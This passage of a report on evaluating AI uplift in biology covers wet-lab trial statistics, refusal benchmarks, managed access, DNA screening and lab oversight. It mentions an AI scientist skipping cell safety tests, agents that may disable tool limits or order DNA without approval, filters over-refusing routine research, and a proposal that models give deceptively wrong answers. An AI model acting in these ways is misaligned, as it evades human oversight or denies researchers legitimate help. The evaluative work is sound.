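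The safeguards seem to have made little difference. Almost 90% of the AI users gave no indication of trouble getting past them. This measure depends on what people chose to mention, and some of the test sets avoid overtly hazardous material, so the models may have had little reason to refuse. Scale AI suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily recognise. This policy would be dangerous for biosafety, because a technician with a legitimate question and nobody else to ask would get the same false answer as an attacker, with no sign that anything was wrong.

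A further weakness is that the results on six of the eight test sets come from only ten people. Each answered many questions, so the results are good evidence about those questions but weaker evidence about novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, so they were beginners in biology but not necessarily in AI.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants had to practise pipetting, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Together, the tasks model the route from a virus's genetic sequence to the virus itself. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, so they had to work out which method, equipment and materials to use.

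All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. The team blocked AI tools for the control group, and email and messaging for both groups. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together, so the scientists who assessed the samples did not know whose they were. The team counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, which kept the randomly assigned groups intact.

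The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
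| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77) | 7% (5 of 76) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture is significant, at 80% against 63%, but that analysis is less reliable because attendance was not randomly assigned.

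The AI group also got further through the tasks it did not finish. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because people must complete the steps in order, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. In a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

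### What nine completions can show

The usual way to compare the groups on the main outcome is the risk ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by the other's:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 = 0.79

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, or about a fifth less likely. But if two more of them had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared to help. The interval around the ratio expresses this fragility. A common approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

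√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

The logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

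Nearly all of that width comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, where 4 and 5 are the numbers of people who finished. The 144 who failed add very little information. The trial's main result therefore depends on nine people, even though it had 153 participants, a budget of nearly two million dollars and eight weeks of data.

The P value for this comparison is 0.759. If AI made no difference and the same nine people would have finished in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising if AI had no effect, but it would also be fairly unsurprising if AI had a moderate effect, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect". The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of a significant result if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

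How many people would it take to detect a doubling reliably? For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, the approximate number in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132, this is

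n = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 250

The trial had fewer than a third as many people because the team planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. About 75 people per group were enough to detect a difference of that size. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot work had suggested.

The trial is evidence against the large effect that many people expected. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 27% of the AI group would finish. The actual rate was 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, well below both that forecast and the 40% in the team's plan. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. I would conclude little more from these numbers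 than that AI probably gives modest help.

Evaluators who cannot recruit 500 people can instead measure an outcome that more participants will reach. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 55% to 75% on a single task takes about 67 people per group. However, success at one task is less closely related to the harm people fear.

### Manual skill or bad advice

Models that outscore virologists on written tests gave beginners little help with lab work, and researchers disagree about why. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes the two studies as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that supports. By that standard, the comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies also differed in their participants'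 experience with AI and in how they defined success. One scored separate pieces of work, while the other required the same person to complete three difficult tasks.

One explanation is that beginners lack the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires. Several findings from the trial fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that it was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

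The results for individual tasks fit less well. The team had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it requires sterile technique and judging cells' health by eye. But more than half of the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI did worst on cloning, which begins with analysis that anyone could do at a desk.

SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong with cloning. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice at the planning stage, when participants chose their materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right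 materials in their last attempt, only 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 people succeeded.

This changes how difficult the manual work appears. If 56 people had a workable plan and 12 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 21%. If only 29 had a workable plan, it was 41%. The higher figure may be too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those without a workable plan might have failed at the bench anyway.

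Bad advice from the models is a better explanation for why AI failed to help than for why so many novices failed, since only 18% of the control group, which had no AI, succeeded at cloning. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and materials, but they also suggested that beginners could not make full use of the models. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. These explanations overlap, because a beginner who asks a vague question is more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to notice that it was wrong.

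The two explanations predict different results for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written questions. If bad advice was the main obstacle, repeating the trial with the same kind of participants should find clearly more uplift. If the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, more people will start lab work with a good plan, but most will still fail until they get practice, demonstrations or machines that do the handling.

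By a rough calculation, better advice could have raised the AI group's completion rate on the cloning task to 32%, against 18% in the control group. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, so that about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group completed the task. That would be substantial uplift on one task, but completion of the whole core sequence would rise by less, because only 18% of the AI group managed virus production. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to expect more uplift from 2026 models, though manual skill may still matter a lot. To separate the effects of planning and manual skill, a new trial should record whether each participant in both groups had a workable plan before starting at the bench.

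The boundary between the two explanations may also move. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. A model that can reliably judge an ambiguous image could teach beginners some of what they now learn by watching a colleague. But the benchmark tests models alone, so it can't show whether a beginner would take the right picture or follow the advice.

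### Why nobody has settled it yet

When Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November 2026, they were still discussing what future trials with better models could find. The published laboratory evidence therefore concerned models more than a year old. One of the trial's co-authors explains the delay in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and the leading developers launched four new models during its eight weeks. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release.

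METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside faster benchmarks for each new model. Each trial would show how far to trust the benchmarks. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't work for open-weight models.

METR thinks people who can run such a trial well are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology benchmarks. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6 million. METR says most costs are fixed, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

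### Trials with experts

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. But they also start from a higher level, which leaves less room for improvement on standard tasks.

The evidence so far comes from written plans. Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, describes the participants as PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. In one trial they wrote a virology protocol, and graders counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to defeat it. *Section 2* of the same summary gives an average of 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both greatly improved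 by the model and credible to carry out.

Reducing the number of fatal errors in a plan from seven to four is an improvement, but the plan would still fail. Error counts also haven't fallen steadily, since people using Opus 4.6 made more errors than people using its predecessor. The trials don't establish whether a trained biologist would find and correct the remaining errors at the bench, as biologists routinely do with ordinary protocols.

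As of mid-2026, nobody had published a wet-lab uplift trial with experts. METR gives several reasons: experts are harder to recruit than students, success is hard to define when the work is new, and dual-use research needs closer oversight. A trial would probably also need a different outcome measure. If nearly every expert can finish a standard task, counting completions won't show whether the model helped, so the evaluators would have to measure speed, quality or the number of failed attempts.

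Surveys of working scientists are a weak substitute for testing people who use the model. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers already have the hand skills that novices lack, so missing tacit knowledge can't be the whole reason, and some lab work, such as growing cells, takes the same time regardless of skill.

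Developers have had to make decisions without this evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. People with a basic technical background fall somewhere between the Active Site novices and the PhD biologists, and the next wet-lab trial should probably recruit them.

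### Outside the trial

Even a trial with enough people, current models and a well-chosen outcome measures only part of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the wet lab trial found fivefold uplift. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to multiply the risk of an attack by whatever uplift a trial reports.

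The Active Site trial left out some practical steps. Participants worked in a working laboratory with a stocked inventory, so they never had to find premises, buy equipment or place an order that a supplier might refuse. The trial therefore could not test supply controls such as synthesis screening. The team also separated the tasks for safety, so nobody had to carry one project from beginning to end. These omissions made the trial easier than reality. But participants had only eight weeks, while a determined person could practise for a year or work with others.

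The trial also left out most of what an institution does. Participants could not ask a colleague, and no supervisor reviewed their plans. They had the equipment of the first laboratory described at the start of this report and the isolation of the second. Its results can't show how much uplift remains when a biosafety officer checks each proposal, or whether people with a fluent AI adviser stop consulting the officer.

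For biosafety, the trial's largest omission is accidents. All participants had safety training, trained safety officers watched them throughout, and the materials were low-risk. These precautions were essential, but they prevented the trial from showing what happens when beginners follow AI advice unsupervised. AI might make beginners safer by answering questions they would be embarrassed to ask. But it might also lead them to attempt work they would otherwise have given up. The trial's results suggest this, because AI users began more tasks and got further through them.

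The trial's main outcomes were completion, progress and speed. Safety officers were already in the room, so a future trial could ask them to log every near miss and every time they had to step in, without telling them which group a participant belonged to. Near misses are far more common than completed workflows, so this log might give a clear answer about accidents well before a trial has enough participants to give one about attacks.

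## Mapping how the model is deployed and used in laboratories

An uplift trial fixes in advance who gets the model, what they use it for and who supervises them. In a working laboratory, nobody may have settled these things, or several people may have settled them separately, so an evaluator has to find out what actually happens. A practical way to do this is to map the work from the first question someone types to the physical experiment:

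1. List everyone who uses the model and every route by which they reach it.
2. Draw the steps of the workflow, and note what passes from each step to the next.
3. Mark every check, meaning any point where a person, a program or a physical barrier could stop a mistake.
4. Name one person or organisation responsible for each check.
5. Ask what would happen if the check failed, and who would notice.

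### Users and access routes

A university's list of licences doesn't cover all the AI use in its laboratories. For example, a student may share a colleague's login, or a technician may use a free chatbot on a phone. Evaluators therefore have to ask people how they work, preferably before asking them what the rules are, and compare their answers with the account records. How people access a model matters because safeguards vary with the means of access, and an open-weight model run on the laboratory's own computer may have none.

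The list of users should also include any AI agent, along with the actions it can take without human approval, such as spending money, placing orders or starting instruments.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, and recommends measuring uplift separately for different users. Insiders matter most in mapping a single laboratory because they have already passed the identity checks and have access to the equipment, so safeguards in the model do less to stop them. The same access also lets a well-meaning but careless researcher skip a review.

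### An example project

Suppose a university group wants an industrial enzyme that survives higher temperatures. A doctoral student gives the task to an AI agent, which uses a biological design tool to generate several altered versions of the enzyme. The student approves one. The agent orders the DNA from a supplier, which ships it to a remote automated laboratory. Robots there make and test the protein, and the agent uses the results to plan the next round.

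| Step | Main check | Who is responsible | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student gives the agent a task | Filter on questions and answers | AI provider | The agent helps with work that should have gone to review first |
| The agent runs the design tool | Access rules and limits built into the tool | The tool's developer | The tool produces a protein with properties nobody wanted |
| The student approves a design | Biosafety review | Group leader, with the university's biosafety committee | The project drifts beyond what the committee approved |
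| The agent orders DNA | Synthesis screening | DNA supplier | The supplier makes and ships a hazardous sequence |
| Robots run the experiment | Customer checks, protocol review, physical containment | Operator of the automated laboratory | An error runs unattended, or a hazard escapes |
| The agent plans the next round | Sign-off by a person | Group leader | A mistake in one round carries over into the next |

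The third column is often the hardest to fill in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's view that scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and companies share responsibility for biological risk. The principle is reasonable, but if six parties are responsible for the same check, each may assume that another is doing it.

The evaluator should also find out whether the agent can get around a check. If it can place an order without the student's approval, the approval step is not enforced. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly describes an AI scientist that, aiming for efficiency, skips safety tests on cells and goes straight to animal tests.

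### When every step follows its rules

Holko (2026) argues in *Toward relational biosecurity* that risk in AI-assisted biology increasingly comes from how components combine. Each component can comply with its own rules while the workflow as a whole produces something unsafe.

This could happen in the enzyme project without anyone intending harm. The biosafety committee approved work on the original enzyme, which is harmless. The design tool proposes a very different version and reports low confidence about how it will behave, but the agent passes on only the sequence. The supplier finds no match in its database of known hazards and ships the DNA. The automated laboratory confirms that the customer is a real university and that the supplier screened the order, then runs the experiment with standard precautions. The new protein is probably harmless, but nobody would know if it weren't, because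 everyone followed their procedure and none of those procedures included assessing it.

Adding checks helps less if the checks share a weakness. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of hazardous designs. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of hazardous designs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get past all three. But if all three compare designs with the same list of known hazards, they will miss the same designs and 20% will get through. Most real sets of checks probably fall between these extremes. An evaluator should therefore record which checks exist and what information each one relies on.

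Holko also draws on research showing that human oversight works only when the overseer understands the context and has the authority to act. The student in the example can reject a design but never saw the confidence figure. A technician at the automated laboratory might notice something odd but doesn't know what the project is for. Holko recommends recording where information came from, carrying uncertainty forward from step to step, and testing across components.

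Her article makes an argument and reports no experiment. She acknowledges that demonstrations of her main example, in which AI-designed sequences pass DNA screening, are still emerging, and that evaluators need new metrics for whole workflows. But evaluators can already run a simple version of her cross-component test by introducing a harmless error at the start, such as a wrong unit or a missing approval number, and recording which check catches it. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) offers a criterion for choosing where to look first, which is whether joining two components creates new speed, scale, access or autonomy. In the example, joining the agent to the automated laboratory does so most clearly, because experiments can then run overnight without anyone from the group watching.

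### Filters and refusals

A model may decline a request because its developer trained it to, or the provider may run a separate filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model. Testing the model alone does not evaluate the filter.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with software that lets it work as an agent. The tests used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, including one that resembles antivenom development, and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed biological hazard. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

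Provider filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. An evaluator who tested the model without its filter could have concluded that it rarely obstructs research, even though more than 40% of these tasks were refused in the product that scientists use.

Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters react to wording rather than the underlying biology. However, the comparison is deliberately hard on filters, because the routine tasks are full of alarming words and the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided them. Wintermute and colleagues also say that refusing a routine task isn't always a mistake, since much of the published research has some potential for misuse.

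Filters may work better on direct questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the first group, and most answered over 98% of the second. The model that refused the largest share of the first group answered only 76.3% of the second. Its unnecessary refusals clustered in topics that the team considered close to the boundary of risk, a group that includes biosafety. The most cautious model could therefore be the least likely to explain safe working practices to a technician who has no biosafety officer to ask.

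BioTIER records only whether a model gave the substantive information requested. In reporting its own results, Reflection AI notes that the test does not check whether an answer is correct or useful, and that a single question cannot show how well a model would resist a persistent attacker.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July with the same questions and marking. In July, one model refused 28 percentage points more of the risky questions. A provider filter produced almost all of that model's refusals in July but none in May. Two other models refused 15 and 12 points fewer, and the fourth barely changed. A laboratory using any of the three that changed would have seen the same model name throughout. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that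 safeguards need frequent testing. For a workflow map, this means dating every test result and regularly rerunning a small, fixed set of questions.

Testing a system's parts is still useful when the whole system is also tested. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested it with different safeguards switched on. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all requests in a test about evading DNA screening. But with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Testing only the finished product would have missed that the early version relied almost entirely on the outer filters to block these requests. The fifth question in the mapping procedure is meant to identify this kind of reliance.

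Refusals also depend on the step in the workflow. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), several leading models refused every attempt at a task about evading DNA screening, even though its wording hid the harmful purpose. They rarely refused to program a laboratory robot. Robot instructions look much the same whatever the experiment is for, so a filter that checks only that step has little evidence of the purpose. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring an agent's tool calls, code and data access together, because warning signs may be spread over many steps. It also doubts that limits built into individual biological tools are enough, since agents may ignore or disable them.

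Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators access the system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters, but in an isolated environment. For the enzyme project, that means using a dummy account with the DNA supplier and simulated robots, so that nothing the agent does results in a real order. The institute also recommends listing in advance the failures that would be unacceptable regardless of the average score. Ordering DNA without approval would be a sensible first item on that list.

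According to *RefusalBench* (2026), nobody yet knows whether strict filters keep attackers from getting meaningful help or mainly obstruct legitimate research. Measuring refusals more accurately does not answer this question.

### Managed access

BioTIER includes 149 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the public but that concern research a verified scientist may legitimately need to discuss. Managed access handles this by checking who the user is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, sets out such a scheme. According to the technology news site Stuff, the framework bases who may use a tool on the tool's level of risk and avoids blanket restrictions. An earlier NTI report, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, describes a range of options between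 fully open and fully closed software.

OpenAI already runs several controlled-access programmes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers its mainline models to vetted organisations, which must describe themselves and their intended uses. Its more capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate route, which *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended in May 2026 to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. Under the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also considers selected institutions' biosafety and security controls before granting them access to a less restricted service.

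An evaluator should ask what the provider checked. Confirming that a university exists doesn't show that a particular group can work safely, and approving the group leader doesn't cover a student who joins later. Someone also has to remove access when people leave. Identity checks can also fail. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic found it hard to judge intent, and linked significant dual-use research to state actors who routinely evade its access controls. It wants to verify users with signals from accounts and institutions, and to retain data to detect misuse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes a similar three-part proposal that combines verifying institutions,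 screening outputs and monitoring behaviour.

Managed access removes some safeguards for the people best placed to use the model's full abilities, so it should get at least as much testing as the public product. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on standard deployment and that trusted access programmes receive less consistent attention. If the enzyme group has special access, the evaluator should test the version the group uses, because the public version's refusal score does not apply to it.

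### Screening the DNA order

Synthesis screening is one of the few checks that still works when someone has designed a sequence with an unfiltered model. The supplier examines both the sequence and the customer. Most sequence checks look for similarity to known pathogens and toxins. This is their main weakness because, as Greenbaum notes, an AI-designed protein can work like a known toxin while sharing little of its sequence. Newer methods try to predict what a sequence does. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools can detect some sequences that AI has reformulated, but the weakness remains.

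A supplier can't always resolve a doubtful case by experiment because, as Greenbaum points out, the biological effect of a new sequence may remain uncertain until someone makes it, and making it can create the danger. Passing the design tool's confidence figure on to the supplier would take almost no effort and help it choose which orders to send to a human expert.

The evaluator needs to know which supplier the agent uses, what that supplier screens, and whether the agent can switch to a cheaper one without asking. Recording only that "the supplier screens its orders" is too vague for the map, because screening requirements in the United States do not bind the whole private market, according to a Belfer Center report, and the law differs between countries.

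### Security tiers for automated laboratories

Biosafety rules mostly classify a laboratory by what it knowingly handles. In *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) propose classifying automated laboratories by latent capability, meaning what they could produce if an attacker took full control. They interviewed 21 people, including laboratory operators, industry professionals and biosecurity experts, and devised the following tiers, each of which includes the safeguards of those below it.

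| Tier | What the laboratory could do if fully compromised | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| AST-0 | Cannot make, modify or grow organisms, viruses or genetic material | None beyond standard practice |
| AST-1 | Can work with such material, but no assessment has placed it in AST-2 | Basic identity checks, DNA sequence screening, basic cybersecurity |
| AST-2 Low | Can make pathogens, or engineer proteins relevant to them | Thorough customer checks, review of protocols, sequencing of incoming material, staff background checks, outside audits |
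| AST-2 High | The same, in conditions that make a compromise more likely or more harmful | Alerts shared between laboratories, sequencing of outgoing material, two-person oversight, isolated control systems, full-scale security exercises |

The conditions that move a laboratory from Low to High include accepting customers' samples, shipping material out and having a large production capacity. The automated laboratory in the example may handle only harmless enzymes, but if its robots could optimise proteins from pathogens equally well, it would belong in AST-2.

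Nobody has yet tested what these laboratories can make. Most of the operators and experts interviewed thought current laboratories could not produce a pathogen without extensive work by on-site staff. Smith and colleagues want the capability tests to use low-risk stand-ins, because a test with a real pathogen would be dangerous and might leave a recipe. They also acknowledge that the tiers do not address someone who spreads work over several laboratories, each of which looks harmless by itself.

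The framework also places unassessed laboratories in AST-1, with light safeguards, so an operator who suspects that its facility belongs in AST-2 has a reason to delay assessment. A workflow map should list "not assessed" as a separate entry.

The tiers are mainly about attacks, but automated laboratories can also have accidents. Smith and colleagues give the example of a unit conversion error that makes a robot produce far more of a toxin than anyone intended or the safety systems were designed to handle. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* adds that people find it harder to follow events in a remote laboratory, so they are less likely to intervene in time. At present, staff on site would probably notice an unusual experiment, but automation is meant to reduce the number of staff needed there.

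Physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, is the last check before an accident harms people. It works the same way whether a typing error, a faulty model or a saboteur caused the problem. But someone has to choose the level of containment beforehand, and in the enzyme example the operator did so without knowing that the design tool's output for the protein was uncertain.

### More experiments and more people doing them

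GovAI argues that biosafety deserves more attention, partly because AI is likely to bring more experiments and more gray zone actors, such as hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories.

The total number of incidents can rise even if no individual laboratory becomes less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that established laboratories run 1,000 experiments a year and 1% of them lead to an incident, for a total of 10. AI then enables 500 more experiments in laboratories without biosafety staff, where the incident rate is 4%. That adds 20 incidents, so the total triples while the number of experiments grows by only half. AI could also lower both rates by catching mistakes, so the overall effect is uncertain until someone collects the data.

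GovAI proposes four measures as next steps:

1. Developers should require biosafety certification or similar assurances before granting managed access to models with high-risk biological capabilities. The same should apply to other controlled tools that pose biological risks.
2. A central registry should collect incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, using a common set of categories and building on existing reporting schemes.
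3. Insurers, funders and investors should take biosafety standards into account.
4. Self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans and runs the experiments, should have standards for physical containment. These should include stop conditions, under which an experiment halts until someone has reviewed it.

The fourth measure would back up the last check in the enzyme project, the group leader's sign-off between rounds, because a busy leader may sign off without looking closely. A simple stop condition could be to halt when a design differs from the approved protein by more than a set amount.

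Under the first measure, gray zone laboratories are the least likely to obtain a certificate, and if they lose access to the best hosted models, they can use open-weight ones that nobody monitors. GovAI's summary doesn't address this drawback. Certification would work better if it came with training and money for laboratories that fail at first. The registry seems the most valuable of the four measures for evaluators, because without it nobody can tell whether the other three reduce accidents.

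### Field testing

A map of laboratory use describes how people say they work, which may differ from how they work after a month with a new tool. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose field testing to study this difference. Evaluators observe people using an AI system under partly controlled conditions over days or weeks, ideally with hundreds or thousands of participants. They randomly assign participants to different versions of the system, then combine conversation records with surveys about what the participants did next. Unlike benchmarks and red-teaming, field testing examines regular use, such as whether people stop checking answers once they trust the system.

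In the enzyme example, evaluators could give some research groups an agent that displays the design tool's confidence and give others one that hides it. After two months, they could compare how often the two sets of groups asked for a biosafety review. This would directly test one of Holko's recommendations, and the study would need only harmless enzymes.

Schwartz and colleagues mainly have education, finance, health care and employment in mind. They accept that field testing is slower and more expensive than benchmarking and needs the protections that apply to any research on people. With biological hazards, the harm could also reach people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators therefore have to use low-risk organisms, simulated orders and deliberate but harmless errors, rather than give an untested AI agent to staff who work with a dangerous pathogen.

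Using harmless organisms as substitutes limits what a field test can establish. Filters seem to react to alarming words, so people working with these organisms may rarely encounter the refusals that would frustrate staff in a high-containment laboratory and perhaps lead them to use an unfiltered model.

Serious accidents are also too rare for a field test to measure how often they happen. If evaluators observe n experiments and see no accident, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the accident rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. After 300 experiments without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 30 accidents a year in a facility that runs 3,000 experiments a year. Evaluators can count near misses instead, as a future uplift trial could, but they would still have to learn about accidents from real laboratories, through a registry like the one GovAI proposes.

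## Assessing whether oversight bodies can do their job

A registry of accidents is useful only if somebody reads it and can make laboratories change their practices. This might be a university's biosafety committee, a national biosafety authority or a government institute that tests AI models. Oversight capacity is the mandate, expertise, staff, information and authority that such a body can use to supervise AI-assisted biology. The body also needs to act quickly, because AI shortens the time between an idea and an experiment.

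An evaluator can check each part separately, and should ask for evidence that the body has used it.

| Part | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The rule in force, and a recent decision that relied on it | The law never took effect, or covers organisms but not the software that designs them |
| Expertise | Reviewers' written comments on a recent AI-assisted project | The body lists an AI expert who has never reviewed a proposal |
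| Staff and budget | Posts filled, money spent and reviews completed last year | Key posts are vacant, or one person holds several part-time |
| Access to information | A case in which the body asked for test results, design records or order histories and got them | It sees only what applicants volunteer |
| Power to stop work | The last project it halted or changed, and who carried out the order | Nobody can say how a stop order would reach the laboratory |
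| Speed | Submission and decision dates for the last 20 cases, including the slowest | The official deadline starts only when staff declare a file complete |

Averaging the scores for the six parts would be a mistake, because the lowest score is usually a better guide to what an oversight body can do than the mean. For example, a committee with excellent reviewers but no power to stop work can only give advice, however well it scores on the other parts.

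### Who oversees what

An institutional biosafety committee at a university, hospital or company reviews proposals before work starts. It typically considers the type of organism, staff qualifications and safety procedures, according to *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, a review of African biosafety governance by Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026). A national biosafety authority applies the law across a country. Kenya's, for example, regulates the contained use, import, transit and environmental release of genetically modified organisms. A government AI testing institute examines models, including for dangerous biological abilities, and normally does not deal with individual laboratories.

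In the enzyme project described earlier, all three bodies could do their jobs and still miss the problem. The committee approved work on the original enzyme. The national authority gets involved once there is a modified organism to contain, move or release. The testing institute may have tested the general-purpose model behind the agent, but probably not the design tool or the automated laboratory. Nobody was responsible for the combination. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues more generally that traditional oversight has often examined pieces of such a chain, while biological AI requires review of the whole.

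Incidents can fall into similar gaps. If someone breaks into a laboratory's design software or robots, the case may belong to both the cybersecurity authority and the biosafety authority. Masisi and colleagues found that the two authorities often have separate reporting routes, which can delay warnings. Responsibility is also split among ministries, with biosafety commonly under environment, biosecurity under defence, and AI under communications or technology. An evaluator can test for this gap in an afternoon by describing such a break-in to each authority and checking whether each says it would call the other first, which would mean that neither is in charge.

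### What African biosafety bodies have to examine

Masisi and colleagues carried out a qualitative review of published research, legislation, national policies and regional frameworks. They chose documents for their relevance and looked for recurring gaps. The bodies they reviewed include Kenya's national biosafety regulator and the committees and advisory bodies that oversee biotechnology in South Africa, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia.

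None of these bodies is explicitly required to assess AI models, biological datasets or algorithm-optimised sequences when it reviews a project for biosafety. No rule in the review requires researchers to disclose that they used AI to design something. The national AI strategies of Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia cover matters such as economic growth, ethics and public services, but overlook AI-assisted biology.

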